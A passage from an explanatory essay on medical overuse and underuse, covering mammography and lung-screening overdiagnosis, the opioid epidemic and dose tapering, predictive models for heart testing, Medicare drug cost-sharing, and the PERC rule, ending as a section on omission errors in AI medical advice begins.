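A woman's choice counted as informed if she had adequate knowledge and her intention about screening matched her attitude towards it. Accurate information about overdiagnosis deterred some women, as the critics claim, but about three-quarters still intended to be screened.

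An independent British panel estimated in 2012 that inviting 10,000 women for mammograms for 20 years from the age of 50 prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer and leads to 129 overdiagnoses. If 13% of them stayed away for all 20 years because of the booklet, a rough calculation suggests that about 6 more women would die of breast cancer and 17 fewer would be treated for a harmless one.

People who think of screening mainly as a way to save lives see those six deaths as harm done by the booklet. They argue that a public health service should not hand out information that predictably leads to more deaths, particularly when overdiagnosis is abstract and its size is uncertain. Supporters of the booklet reply that 17 women would keep a breast or avoid radiotherapy, and that the decision belongs to the woman whose body it is. They add that doctors would never defend withholding a common side effect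 of surgery on the grounds that patients who knew about it might refuse the operation.

The second view is more convincing here. If a woman declines screening because she understands that it causes about three overdiagnoses for each death it prevents, she is not missing care that, by her own standards, clearly does more good than harm. In the British statin dispute, by contrast, high-risk patients stopped taking a useful drug after reading an incorrect figure for its side effects, so their decision was not informed.

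But the trial also gives the critics some support. Even with the fuller booklet, 71% of the women lacked adequate knowledge, so some of those put off screening may have misunderstood what they read. The test was demanding because women had to know approximate numbers as well as ideas. When Hersch and colleagues counted understanding of the ideas alone, 50% of the women with the fuller booklet made an informed choice, compared with 19% of the others. The trial measured intentions, which people do not always act on. Many of the doubters might still attend if they received an invitation letter with an appointment already booked.

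### Mammograms from the age of 40

In 2009 the same Task Force had stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties, and the angry reception of that decision gave Redberg the idea for "Less Is More". In April 2024 the panel reversed itself and recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. Breast cancer had become more common among women in their forties, and Black women were about 40% more likely than white women to die of it.

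The panel's computer models suggested that starting at 40 instead of 50 would prevent another 1.3 deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening, and 1.8 per 1,000 among Black women. The models also predicted many more false alarms and some more overdiagnosis.

Woloshin and three colleagues pointed out in a dissent in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that there were no new trials of mammography in women in their forties, and that the older trials had not found a clear reduction in deaths at that age. The panel had therefore relied on models that assumed a benefit. This is a fair criticism, and the panel's return to a starting age of 40 is weak evidence that the 2009 advice led to deaths. The rise in breast cancer is not evidence of this either, because fewer mammograms would have reduced diagnoses in that age group.

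### Lung cancer

Longer follow-up removed most of the apparent overdiagnosis in lung cancer screening. The National Lung Screening Trial assigned about 53,000 Americans aged 55 to 74, all current or former heavy smokers, to three annual CT scans or three annual chest X-rays. The CT scans reduced deaths from lung cancer by about 20%, preventing one death for every 320 people screened.

Edward Patz and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 18% of the cancers found by CT screening were overdiagnosed. After about six years, doctors had diagnosed some 120 more lung cancers in the CT group than in the X-ray group. The scans had found 649 cancers, and

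120 ÷ 649 ≈ 18%

The trial's investigators repeated the comparison after about 11 years. By then the CT group had 1,701 lung cancers and the X-ray group had 1,681, so the excess had shrunk to 20, or about 3% of 649. Most of the earlier excess had been cancers that the scans found a few years early and that would eventually have made people ill. In the prostate trial, by contrast, most of the excess remained after 23 years.

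The 3% figure is uncertain because chance could easily create or hide a difference of 100 cancers between groups of this size. Participants also had only three scans, whereas current advice is to have one every year while eligible, which gives more opportunity for overdiagnosis. Even so, someone who declined a scan because of the 18% figure was relying on an estimate that was probably several times too high.

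The US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended yearly CT scans for lung cancer since 2013. It now recommends them for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. In a 2024 national survey, fewer than one in five eligible people were up to date with screening. American Cancer Society researchers estimated that screening everyone eligible would prevent about 62,000 deaths over five years, compared with about 15,000 at the current rate.

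Fear of overdiagnosis is unlikely to be the main reason so few eligible people get a lung scan. Many have never heard of it, doctors often lack the smoking history they need to identify who is eligible, and Medicare pays for a first scan only after a separate counselling visit. A year after the Task Force advised every man against PSA testing, 31% of men over 50 were still having the test annually. A much smaller share of eligible people now get the lung scan, which the Task Force recommends.

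## Opioids for chronic pain: when a claim of undertreatment did harm

In the 1990s, American doctors acted on a warning about undertreatment much like those that opponents of the "too much medicine" critique now give. Pain specialists argued that many people were suffering needlessly because doctors were too afraid of opioids, the family of drugs that includes morphine, oxycodone and heroin. Doctors then prescribed far more opioids. Between 1999 and 2014, more than 165,000 Americans died of overdoses involving prescription opioids.

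### Pain from cancer and surgery

The specialists were right that pain was undertreated in patients with cancer and patients recovering from surgery. In 1994, Charles Cleeland and colleagues reported on about 1,300 American outpatients whose cancer had spread. Two-thirds had pain or took painkillers every day, and 42% of those with pain were on drugs too weak for the pain they described. According to a 1992 federal guideline, the usual practice after surgery, injecting an opioid "as needed", left at least half of patients in pain.

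Withholding opioids from patients recovering from surgery or dying of cancer was clearly underuse. Opioids relieve both kinds of pain, and the risk of addiction is easier to accept in these patients. Most people need the drug for only a few days after an operation, and someone dying of cancer has less reason to worry about dependence.

*At a Crossroads*, a review of opioid addiction and its treatment, reports that specialists then asked why doctors reserved long-term opioids for cancer when other chronic pain could be just as bad. The question was fair, because bad backs and arthritic knees make millions of people miserable. But answering it required knowing whether opioids still relieve pain after months or years and how many patients become addicted in that time, and nobody had run a long trial to find out.

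### The evidence that addiction was rare

Much of the reassurance about addiction came from a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1980. Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one opioid. They found four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients who received an opioid. But these patients had taken opioids during short hospital stays, and nobody followed them after they went home, so the letter could not show what happens to people who take opioids at home for years.

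In 2017, David Juurlink and colleagues in Toronto published a study of the 608 articles that had cited the letter. About 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. NPR Illinois (2017) reported that some articles "grossly misrepresented" the letter's conclusions. CBS News quotes one that described pain patients with no history of drug abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". The journal has since attached a warning to the letter, which Becker, in a BMJ editorial, called an unprecedented step. *The opioid epidemic*, a later review, wrongly places the four cases of addiction after the patients had left hospital.

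The same review describes another influential study, which did cover long-term use but followed only 38 patients. It found misuse in two of them, or 5%. With so few patients, the true rate could have been from below 1% to about 18%. In 2015, Kevin Vowles and colleagues reviewed later studies and estimated that 8 to 12% of chronic pain patients on opioids were addicted, roughly 300 times the rate in the 1980 letter.

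In 1989, after treating a 17-year-old with leukaemia, two doctors coined the term "pseudoaddiction" for patients who seem addicted but demand drugs because their pain is undertreated. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea, none of which had tested it empirically. It may well be true of some patients, but a doctor who accepted it could treat a demand for more opioids as proof that the dose was too low, which made the claim of undertreatment very hard to disprove.

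### Standards, laws and marketing

In 1996, two American pain societies jointly recommended opioids for chronic non-cancer pain, even as a first treatment, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*. Many states then passed laws protecting doctors who prescribed high doses for long periods. The American Pain Society also wanted doctors to check pain as routinely as vital signs such as pulse and temperature. The Veterans Affairs health system adopted pain as "the fifth vital sign" in 1999, and in 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued standards on assessing and treating pain.

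The Joint Commission is often blamed for the epidemic, but it rejects that blame. In *Dismantling the opioid crisis* (2019), a letter to a medical journal, one of its executives pointed out that the commission did not invent the "fifth vital sign". The American Hospital Association (2016) reported that the commission has also said its standards never required doctors to use drugs. Both points are correct, but a hospital that has to record pain scores has a reason to lower them, and a tablet does that faster than physiotherapy. According to *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse*, drug companies had also paid for the commission's teaching materials and for the state medical boards' policy on chronic pain, or had paid people who wrote them.

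The most heavily marketed opioid was OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. The GAO, which audits for Congress, found in *Prescription Drugs* (2003) that Purdue urged doctors, including those in primary care, to prescribe it as a first opioid for moderate to severe non-cancer pain. *Harmful Marketing* reports that the company increased its sales force from 318 to 671 and the number of doctors it targeted from 33,000 to 94,000. OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, according to The Conversation. In 2007, Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, paid about $600 million in fines and civil payments for misbranding the drug as non-addictive, according to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective in Light of the Opioid Epidemic*.

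According to an extract on Drug Policy Facts, the GAO could not tell in 2003 whether the growth in prescriptions had caused the abuse of OxyContin, because the data were too poor. Abby Alpert and colleagues later found a better test in a few states that made doctors fill in a three-part form for each strong opioid prescription, with one copy going to the state. Purdue's research, described in *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, found that these forms put doctors off, and the company seems to have marketed OxyContin less in those states. The supply of the drug there was less than half that in other states. Before 1996, the states with the forms had more overdose deaths than the others, but after that their deaths rose much more slowly.

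That comparison is good evidence that OxyContin and its marketing caused many deaths. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the specialists' argument, because doctors heard that argument in every state. But Purdue would have found it much harder to sell a strong opioid to family doctors if respected specialists had not already told those doctors they were undertreating pain.

### Sales and deaths

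*Vital Signs* (Paulozzi, Jones and colleagues, 2011) reports that the rate of overdose deaths from opioid painkillers in 2008 was nearly four times the rate in 1999. Sales, measured by weight in equivalent doses of morphine, also quadrupled between 1999 and 2010, when they were enough to give every American adult a standard dose every four hours for a month. The number of prescriptions grew more slowly, because the average prescription also became larger. Woloshin and Schwartz, who used the epidemic as an example of commercially driven overuse, mistakenly wrote that prescriptions had quadrupled by 2008.

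Opioid painkillers were involved in 14,800 deaths in 2008. Of the 27 states with above-average overdose death rates, 21 also had above-average opioid sales, compared with five of the other 24 (counting the District of Columbia as a state). Tom Frieden, then head of the CDC and now a campaigner for wider treatment of high blood pressure, said the overdoses were at "epidemic levels" in the CDC's *Prescription painkiller overdoses at epidemic levels* (2011).

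Many of the people who died were not the patients to whom doctors had prescribed the drugs. In 2010, about 12 million Americans used prescription painkillers without a prescription or for the high. The usual definition of overuse, like that of underuse, covers only the patient, so it leaves out a teenager who takes a grandparent's leftover tablets.

### The trials that came too late

The first long trial of opioids against other painkillers for chronic pain appeared in 2018, more than 20 years after the launch of OxyContin. *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function* (Krebs, Gravely and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial. SPACE, as it was called, randomly assigned 240 American veterans with moderate to severe back pain or arthritis of the hip or knee to one of two treatments for a year. One group took opioids such as morphine and oxycodone, and the other began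 with paracetamol or anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. A pharmacist adjusted each patient's drugs and doses within the assigned group until they worked as well as possible.

| After 12 months | Opioids | Other painkillers |
|---|---|---|
| Interference of pain with daily life (0 to 10, lower is better) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Intensity of pain (0 to 10, lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Patients whose interference score improved by at least 30% | 59% | 61% |
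| Patients whose pain intensity improved by at least 30% | 41% | 54% |
| Average number of side effects from a list of 19 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Both groups had started at about 5.4 on both scales, so both improved. Opioids did not help patients function better, left them with slightly more pain and caused twice as many side effects. The 95% confidence interval for interference with daily life ran from 0.5 points in favour of opioids to 0.7 points against them. Opioids are therefore unlikely to have even a one-point advantage on average, the smallest difference Krebs and colleagues considered important.

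Patients knew which drugs they were taking, which could have biased their answers. But before the trial they had rated opioids much more effective than the alternatives, so any bias probably favoured opioids. A more serious limitation is that 87% of the patients were men and most took fairly low doses. The trial was also too small to measure rates of addiction or death, and an average can hide a few people who do much better on opioids.

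Shorter trials help explain why so many doctors believed in the treatment. *Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia*, a review published in July 2026, pooled trials in people with back pain or osteoarthritis. In eight trials that lasted less than three weeks on average, patients on opioids were 42% more likely to get meaningful relief than those in the comparison groups. About a third of the comparison patients got such relief, so doctors had to treat about seven people for one more to benefit. In three trials that lasted about seven weeks, patients on opioids were only 4% more likely to get meaningful relief, though this estimate was imprecise. The improvement doctors saw in the first two weeks was probably real, but it may not have lasted.

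### How the claim differed from the one about blood pressure

Surveys of untreated pain and of untreated high blood pressure both find many people who aren't getting effective treatment. But a treatment is underused only if its benefit clearly exceeds its harm. Dozens of randomised trials had shown that blood pressure drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes before WHO called for treating hundreds of millions more people. The pain specialists had good evidence for opioids in cancer and surgical patients. They had shown that people with chronic pain were suffering, but not that opioids would help them. They extended the treatment to these patients anyway, who had different pain, would take the drugs for far longer and had a greater risk of addiction.

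A doctor could have noticed this gap in the trial evidence in 1996, without knowing how many people would die. No trial has tested giving statins to 30-year-olds for decades either, but acting without a trial is much less dangerous in that case because statins rarely cause serious harm and are not addictive.

### The 2016 guideline becomes a limit

In March 2016, the CDC published a guideline for primary care doctors treating chronic pain. It advised them to prefer other treatments to opioids, to take extra care at daily doses equivalent to 50 mg of morphine or more, and to avoid or carefully justify doses of 90 mg or more. If the harms of an existing prescription outweighed its benefits, it advised doctors to work with the patient to taper, or gradually reduce, the dose. The advice was voluntary and did not cover cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care.

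Some states and health systems nevertheless imposed strict dose limits with few exceptions, regardless of the patient's risk, according to *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*. Insurers did the same. In 2019, three of the guideline's authors complained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that people were using the guideline to justify hard limits and abrupt cuts that it did not recommend.

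The evidence against starting opioids does not show that a patient who has taken them for years should stop. The SPACE trial excluded people already on long-term opioids. Their bodies have adapted to the drug, so reducing the dose can cause withdrawal, worse pain and despair. Some people then turn to street drugs of unknown strength.

### What happened when doctors cut doses

Alicia Agnoli and colleagues studied 113,618 American patients who had taken at least 50 mg of opioids a day for a year. After doctors began to reduce a patient's dose, overdoses were 68% more common than among patients whose dose stayed the same, and mental health crises were twice as common, according to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021). Faster cuts and higher starting doses carried more risk. The absolute increase was about 3 to 4 events per 100 patients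 a year, Psychiatric News (2021) reported. The overdose count included hospital visits for withdrawal, which a dose cut can cause directly.

These figures could also mislead because doctors are more likely to cut the dose of a patient who is already doing badly. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, addressed part of this problem by comparing the same 19,377 patients before and after tapering. In the second year after a taper began, overdose or withdrawal was 57% more common than before it, and mental health crises 52% more common. This rules out lasting differences between patients as the explanation, but not a recent crisis that both prompted the taper and led to later harm.

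Other studies found less harm from tapering, or no clear harm. *Comparative Effectiveness* covered 199,836 people on stable long-term opioids and found a small rise in overdose or suicide after tapering. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose among people on long-term opioid therapy*, a Canadian study, found no clear link between tapering and overdose among patients without a diagnosed addiction. But about 70% of its patients took less than 50 mg a day, and the researchers counted smaller dose cuts as tapering than Agnoli did.

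Timing may matter as well. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose Among Long-Term Higher-Dose Opioid Users*, published in 2025, covers people who had recently begun long-term treatment at higher doses. Those whose doctors began tapering within three months had fewer overdoses over the following year. None of these studies was randomised. Together they suggest that an early, moderate reduction is fairly safe and that a forced cut after years on a high dose is dangerous, a difference that a single limit for everybody does not take into account.

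The CDC (2022) revised its guideline largely because of such evidence. The new version cites studies that linked stopping long-term, high-dose opioids to mental health crises, overdoses and deaths, though one linked it to more suicides but fewer overdoses. The CDC dropped the 90 mg threshold from its recommendations, warned against using them as an inflexible standard, and suggested cutting doses by 10% a month or less for people who had taken opioids for a year or more. In July 2025, the Food and Drug Administration ordered new labels with a warning about the risks of long-term use and a reminder not to stop the drugs suddenly in dependent patients.

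### Patients who now go without

The US opioid prescription rate more than halved between 2012 and 2023. Overdose deaths kept rising for most of that time because illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, had replaced prescription drugs as the main cause. The fall in prescriptions does not show how many people now lack useful pain relief, since many of those prescriptions did more harm than good. But some patients cannot get a doctor to consider their case. In 2018, Pooja Lagisetty and colleagues had callers pose as patients on long-term opioids, and about 40% of the 194 Michigan clinics they phoned refused to take them on.

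The cutback also reached people with cancer. Andrea Enzinger and colleagues studied older Americans who died of cancers with a poor outlook. Between 2007 and 2017, the share who filled an opioid prescription near the end of life fell from 42% to about 36%, while the share who went to an emergency department in pain rose from 13% to 20%. The CDC's 2016 guideline cannot have caused all of the decline, which began long before it. Some of these patients may have had other pain relief, but the rise in emergency visits suggests that many did not have enough.

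## Heart-attack testing and drug charges: can care be cut selectively?

Opioid dose limits hurt some patients because states and insurers applied them uniformly. Critics of the "too much medicine" movement expect most attempts to cut waste to do similar harm. Economists have used patient records to study the problem that Rosenbaum illustrated with an imaginary cardiologist.

### Whom doctors test for a blocked artery

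A patient who comes to an emergency department with chest pain or breathlessness may have a blocked artery in the heart. To find out, doctors can order a stress test, which records how the heart responds to exercise, or an angiogram. If they find a serious blockage, they can open the artery with a stent or bypass it surgically. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) used machine learning to examine whether doctors order these tests for the right people.

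The researchers mainly analyzed the records of nearly 250,000 emergency visits to a large American hospital, and they repeated the analysis in a national sample of Medicare patients. They trained a model on patients whom doctors had tested. The model used the information in a patient's record at the time of the visit to predict how likely a test was to lead to a stent or a bypass. The researchers then compared the model's predictions for other patients with doctors' decisions about them.

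Doctors tested many people whom the model rated low-risk, and those tests rarely led to treatment. On average, testing cost about $90,000 for each year of life it gained, which American economists usually consider good value. But the average was that low only because it included very useful tests as well as nearly useless ones. Among the lowest-risk patients, each year of life gained cost more than $1 million.

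Doctors also failed to test many people whom the model rated high-risk. A 2019 draft of the study estimated that, in a national sample, about 53% of the tests were wasted and doctors did not order about 43% of the tests that would have been worth their cost.

### What happened to the patients nobody tested

Overtesting is fairly easy to measure because every test has a result, but undertesting is harder because nobody knows what a skipped test would have found. The model used only the records, while the doctor could see the patient. If a man had a healthy colour and his chest hurt only when someone pressed on it, the doctor may have had a good reason to send him home, whatever the model predicted.

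Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. The patients whom the model rated high-risk had heart attacks or died at rates that would normally justify a test. This suggests that doctors had misjudged some of them.

This suggests the model had identified people in danger, but not that testing would have saved them. Some may have been too frail for surgery, and others may have died of something unrelated to the heart. The researchers therefore compared patients across shifts. Some emergency teams order more tests than others, and patients do not choose which team is on duty when they fall ill, so high-risk patients on a high-testing shift should be much like those on a low-testing one, except that more of them are tested.

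High-risk patients who arrived on high-testing shifts were less likely to die, while low-risk patients had no detectable benefit. Staff on those shifts might also have been more numerous or more careful in other ways, but one would then expect low-risk patients to benefit too, unless good care helps only people who are very ill.

The comparison of deaths also makes up for a weakness in the model, which counted a test as useful if it led to a stent or a bypass. Some stents do patients little good, so the model may partly have predicted doctors' enthusiasm for stents. That enthusiasm would not explain why high-risk patients seen on shifts with more testing died less often.

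A hospital that earns money from tests has a reason to test too many people, but no reason to leave out those most likely to need treatment, so greed is a poor explanation for this combination of errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors relied on too simple a picture of risk. They also found signs that doctors gave too much weight to obvious symptoms, especially chest pain, which makes it easier to miss a patient whose heart attack causes only nausea or tiredness.

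### Threshold errors and targeting errors

A doctor deciding whom to test can make two kinds of error. A threshold error is testing at too low or too high a level of estimated risk, for example by testing everyone whose chance of a blocked artery seems to be above one in 1,000. A targeting error is misjudging who is at high risk, and so testing low-risk patients while missing high-risk ones.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients come to an emergency department. Of the 100 high-risk patients, 20% have a blocked artery, as do 1% of the 900 low-risk patients, for a total of 29 people. The doctors cannot tell which group a patient belongs to, so they judge by how suspicious the symptoms look, which is only loosely related to the true risk.

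| Symptoms | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients | Blocked arteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 40 | 100 | 9 |
| Somewhat suspicious | 30 | 200 | 8 |
| Not suspicious | 30 | 600 | 12 |

At present the doctors test anyone whose symptoms look at least somewhat suspicious. The next table compares this policy with a higher threshold, a lower threshold and better targeting, assuming the test finds every blockage.

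| Whom the doctors test | Tests | Blockages found | Blockages missed | Tests that find a blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat suspicious symptoms | 370 | 17 | 12 | 4.6% |
| Only very suspicious symptoms | 140 | 9 | 20 | 6.4% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 29 | 0 | 2.9% |
| The 100 high-risk patients | 100 | 20 | 9 | 20% |

Raising the threshold spares 200 low-risk patients a test but doubles the number of high-risk patients who go untested, from 30 to 60. Doctors miss 20 blockages instead of 12. Judged by the tests alone, the policy would seem to have worked, because there were 62% fewer tests and a larger share of them found a blockage. Lowering the threshold would find every blockage but would require 630 more tests.

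With better targeting, doctors find more blockages than under the present policy, using about a quarter of the tests. No real model could sort patients as perfectly as in the last row. But even a moderately better ranking of patients would let doctors do fewer tests without missing more blockages, which changing the threshold cannot do.

### A natural experiment with drug charges

Insurers often try to reduce waste by making patients pay more of the cost, on the theory that people will give up the care they value least. Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2021), in *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing*, tested this theory using a quirk in Medicare's drug insurance. In its standard form, patients paid about a quarter of the cost of their drugs until total spending for the year reached roughly $2,500. They then paid full price up to a second, much higher limit, and almost nothing after that. Americans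 called the full-price range the "donut hole". The count restarted each January.

People could join in the month they turned 65, and they got the whole $2,500 allowance no matter how late in the year they joined. In 2008, this came to $228 a month for someone who joined in February, with 11 months to cover, and $628 a month for someone who joined in September, with four. A person's birth month therefore largely determined how soon their drugs became expensive.

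The researchers studied 358,706 people who joined between 2007 and 2012. They used each person's drug spending in the first 90 days to predict who was likely to reach the donut hole. The table compares people who joined early in the year with those who joined later.

| Drug spending in the first 90 days | Drugs collected in December by early joiners | Deaths in December among early joiners |
|---|---|---|
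| Lowest 70% | No difference | No clear difference |
| 71st to 97th percentile | Fewer | More |
| Highest 3% | More | Fewer |

In the middle group, 35% of those who joined in February finished the year in the donut hole, compared with under 1% of those who joined in September. In December, the February joiners collected about 25 fewer days' supply of drugs, counting each drug separately, which is roughly a fifth of what a typical member of the middle group collected that month.

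For every $100 a month less in their allowance, 1.6 more people per 10,000 died in December, from a baseline of about 12 per 10,000. Chandra and colleagues also give this 13.9% increase in the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024. Their first draft linked a price rise of about a third to a 33% increase in monthly deaths. The two percentages measure different changes, but the later analysis is more reliable. Its estimate is still imprecise, since the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 27%.

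The reversal among the biggest spenders is strong evidence that drug prices caused the deaths. Early joiners in that group had time to get through the donut hole, so their drugs were cheap again by December, while late joiners were still paying full price. If people born early in the year were simply less healthy, they should have died more often in every group. Early joiners were also a few months older, but age explains less than a tenth of the difference.

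As a further check, Chandra and colleagues repeated the analysis 541 times among similar people whose birth month did not affect their drug allowance, such as 66-year-olds. Only 14 of these comparisons gave an effect as large as the original estimate. They also found that the effect on deaths was significant only before 2011, when the government began to close the donut hole. However, the later estimate was too uncertain to rule out an effect of the same size, which weakens this check.

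### Which drugs patients gave up

The patients cut back on important drugs. About half of the reduction was in drugs for the heart and blood vessels, diabetes and lung disease, including statins and blood pressure tablets. Chandra and colleagues used another predictive model to identify the patients most likely to have a heart attack or stroke without treatment. For every $100 a month less, the riskiest third collected 2.5 fewer days' supply of heart and blood pressure drugs in December, while everyone else collected 0.6 fewer. The riskiest third took about 40% more medicine overall, so they had more to cut, but that probably explains only part of the fourfold difference.

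Poverty does not seem to be the main reason, because patients cut back by similar amounts in rich and poor neighbourhoods. Many were apparently waiting for the low prices to return. The drop in use was sharpest in December, and in January those who had waited collected extra supplies. In the researchers' 2022 survey of 200 patients, only a third thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

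A few weeks without tablets could kill someone, even though trials of these drugs last for years, because stopping some of them suddenly can itself do harm, as it can with opioids. In a small 1975 trial, researchers alternated propranolol, a blood pressure drug, with a placebo in 20 heart patients. Ten patients had serious heart problems, all during the placebo periods, shortly after the drug had stopped. Abruptly stopping insulin, inhalers or steroids can also cause harm. The sudden interruption may therefore explain part of the increase in deaths, and a charge that led people to taper their drugs under a doctor's supervision might do less damage.

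The savings were small for the harm done. The researchers estimated that patients and insurers saved about $11,300 for each year of life lost. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, about $74,000, is below the $100,000 or more that American economists usually consider worth paying for a year of life. Some of the drugs patients gave up may well have been useless, but the charge did not distinguish them from useful ones.

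The study covers only people's first year in the scheme, and some may later have learned to plan for the donut hole, which the government has since closed. But ordinary insurance charges rely on the same assumption that patients know which care they can safely do without.

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment had already cast doubt on that assumption. Beginning in the 1970s, Joseph Newhouse and colleagues randomly assigned several thousand Americans under 65 to free care or to plans that charged them part of the cost. People who had to pay used less care, but they cut back on effective and ineffective treatment by about the same proportion. Having to pay had little measurable effect on the average person's health, but poor people with high blood pressure did worse than those given free care because their blood pressure was less well controlled. The two studies are compatible, because most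 people in the RAND experiment were fairly healthy and skipping treatment was less dangerous for them than for 65-year-olds on several drugs.

### A bedside rule that reduced scans

Doctors have had more success with scans for blood clots in the lungs. Missing a clot can be fatal, and *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) argues that fear of missing one leads emergency doctors to investigate too many people. The scan uses radiation and an injected dye, and a patient found to have a clot has to take blood thinners for months.

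The rule they tested, called PERC, is a list of eight checks, including whether the patient is 50 or older, has a fast pulse, has coughed up blood or has had a clot before. A doctor uses it only after judging that a clot is unlikely. If all eight answers are no, the doctor does no further tests for a clot.

*Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018) reports the results of the PROPER trial. Fourteen French emergency departments each used the rule for one period and their normal practice for another, in random order. The trial included 1,916 patients, with an average age of 44.

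| Outcome | With the rule | Normal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Had a scan for a lung clot | 13% | 23% |
| Clot found at the first visit | 14 patients (1.5%) | 26 patients (2.7%) |
| Clot missed at first and found within three months | 1 patient (0.1%) | None |

Patients also spent about half an hour less in the emergency department when doctors used the rule, and fewer were admitted to hospital. The rule spared roughly 96 people a scan and missed one clot. If a missed clot is 100 times as bad as a needless scan, those two effects almost cancel out, and the shorter stays and avoided admissions make the rule better overall. But the trial could not rule out a missed-clot rate of up to 0.8%, which would be about eight missed clots for every 100 scans avoided. That is below the researchers' limit of 1.5%, but some patients would consider it too high.

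Doctors using the rule found 12 fewer clots at the first visit, but only one more turned up later. The difference at the first visit was just short of statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. Or some of the clots found under normal practice may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they were small and would have dissolved without treatment.

Before the trial, some doctors feared that the rule would fail in Europe. Jeffrey Kline, in an editorial quoted by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, attributed this fear to the larger share of European patients who are found to have a clot when tested. The French results are reassuring, but doctors can use the rule to skip a scan only for patients under 50 whom they already consider unlikely to have a clot.

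### Newer trials of tests and predictive tools

A good prediction helps patients only if doctors act on it and the treatment that follows works. RAPIDx AI, a trial in 12 Australian hospitals, gave emergency doctors computer-generated advice about patients with suspected heart problems. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reported that the tool was safe, increased the use of recommended drugs and led to more appropriate decisions about angiograms. But over six months the tool did not reduce the combined rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and unplanned returns to hospital for heart problems.

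According to the conference publisher Medicom, angiograms became slightly less common among the 2,441 patients without a typical heart attack (one caused by a clot in a diseased artery). Supporters of such tools hope for this kind of selective cut. When the researchers excluded 165 patients with the most obvious kind of heart attack, the tool appeared to reduce cardiovascular deaths and heart attacks by 19%. This analysis was exploratory and the result was only just statistically significant, so another trial would have to confirm it.

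Other tools have proved more accurate but have not yet been shown to help patients live longer. UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025) describes a program that reads electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). At three American sites, it identified severe heart attacks more accurately than standard triage, with fewer missed cases and far fewer false alarms. Changing only the threshold for raising an alarm would normally reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other, so the improvement was in targeting.

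Hospitals may also fail to reduce care when they adopt a better test. PRESC1SE-MI, a trial covering 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals in 11 countries, compared one-hour and three-hour methods of ruling out a heart attack with repeated troponin tests. Clinical Lab Products (2026) reports that the faster method was just as safe, with 1.1% of patients dying or having a new heart attack within 30 days, compared with 1.2% with the slower one. Yet patients did not go home sooner. Many other things can keep someone in an emergency department, such as a shortage of doctors to discharge them.

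More testing does not automatically help either. The British Heart Foundation's *Study finds no benefit of heart CT scan* reports on 3,170 people with chest pain whose doctors had already ruled out a heart attack. Offering them a CT scan of the heart's arteries did not reduce heart attacks or cardiac deaths over three years. This is consistent with Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who found that extra testing benefited only high-risk patients, but it is a reason to be wary of correcting undertesting by scanning everyone with chest pain.

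A more direct test of their approach is planned. NIH's *Project 1* (2024), an American government grant record, describes HeartSpot, a system that estimates each emergency patient's risk of a heart attack. The researchers intend to introduce it at random across a large health system, focusing on patients with dementia. The NBER, the economics research organisation running the project, says the trial will measure whether the tool improves patients' health as well as doctors' decisions.

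### When selective cutting works

The critics are right about cuts that treat all care alike, because a charge or a quota provides no new information about which patients need treatment. The drug charges were especially harmful because they left the choice to patients, most of whom did not know that stopping their drugs was dangerous.

But PROPER shows that doctors can cut wasteful care without losing useful care. The doctors had a reliable way to identify patients who were very unlikely to have a clot, and they dropped the scan only for those patients. Doctors do not need to select patients when they drop a treatment that helps almost nobody, such as keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. When they keep a test and cut the treatment after it, as in active surveillance of prostate cancer, they can select patients by the test result.

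Anyone who cuts care also needs to count the cases that doctors miss afterwards. The PROPER researchers could do this in three months, because a dangerous clot usually becomes apparent quickly. The harm from stopping a statin or a cancer screening programme may take ten years or more to appear, so a health service could report savings long before it could know whether the cut was safe. For such care, the safest cuts are among people whom earlier trials have shown to be at low risk.

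## AI medical advice: harm from what is left out

More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI figures in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can harm users by recommending something dangerous (an error of commission) or by leaving out something they need (an error of omission). Omissions are harder to notice because an answer that leaves out an urgent test can read just as well as one that includes it.

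### How NOHARM scores advice

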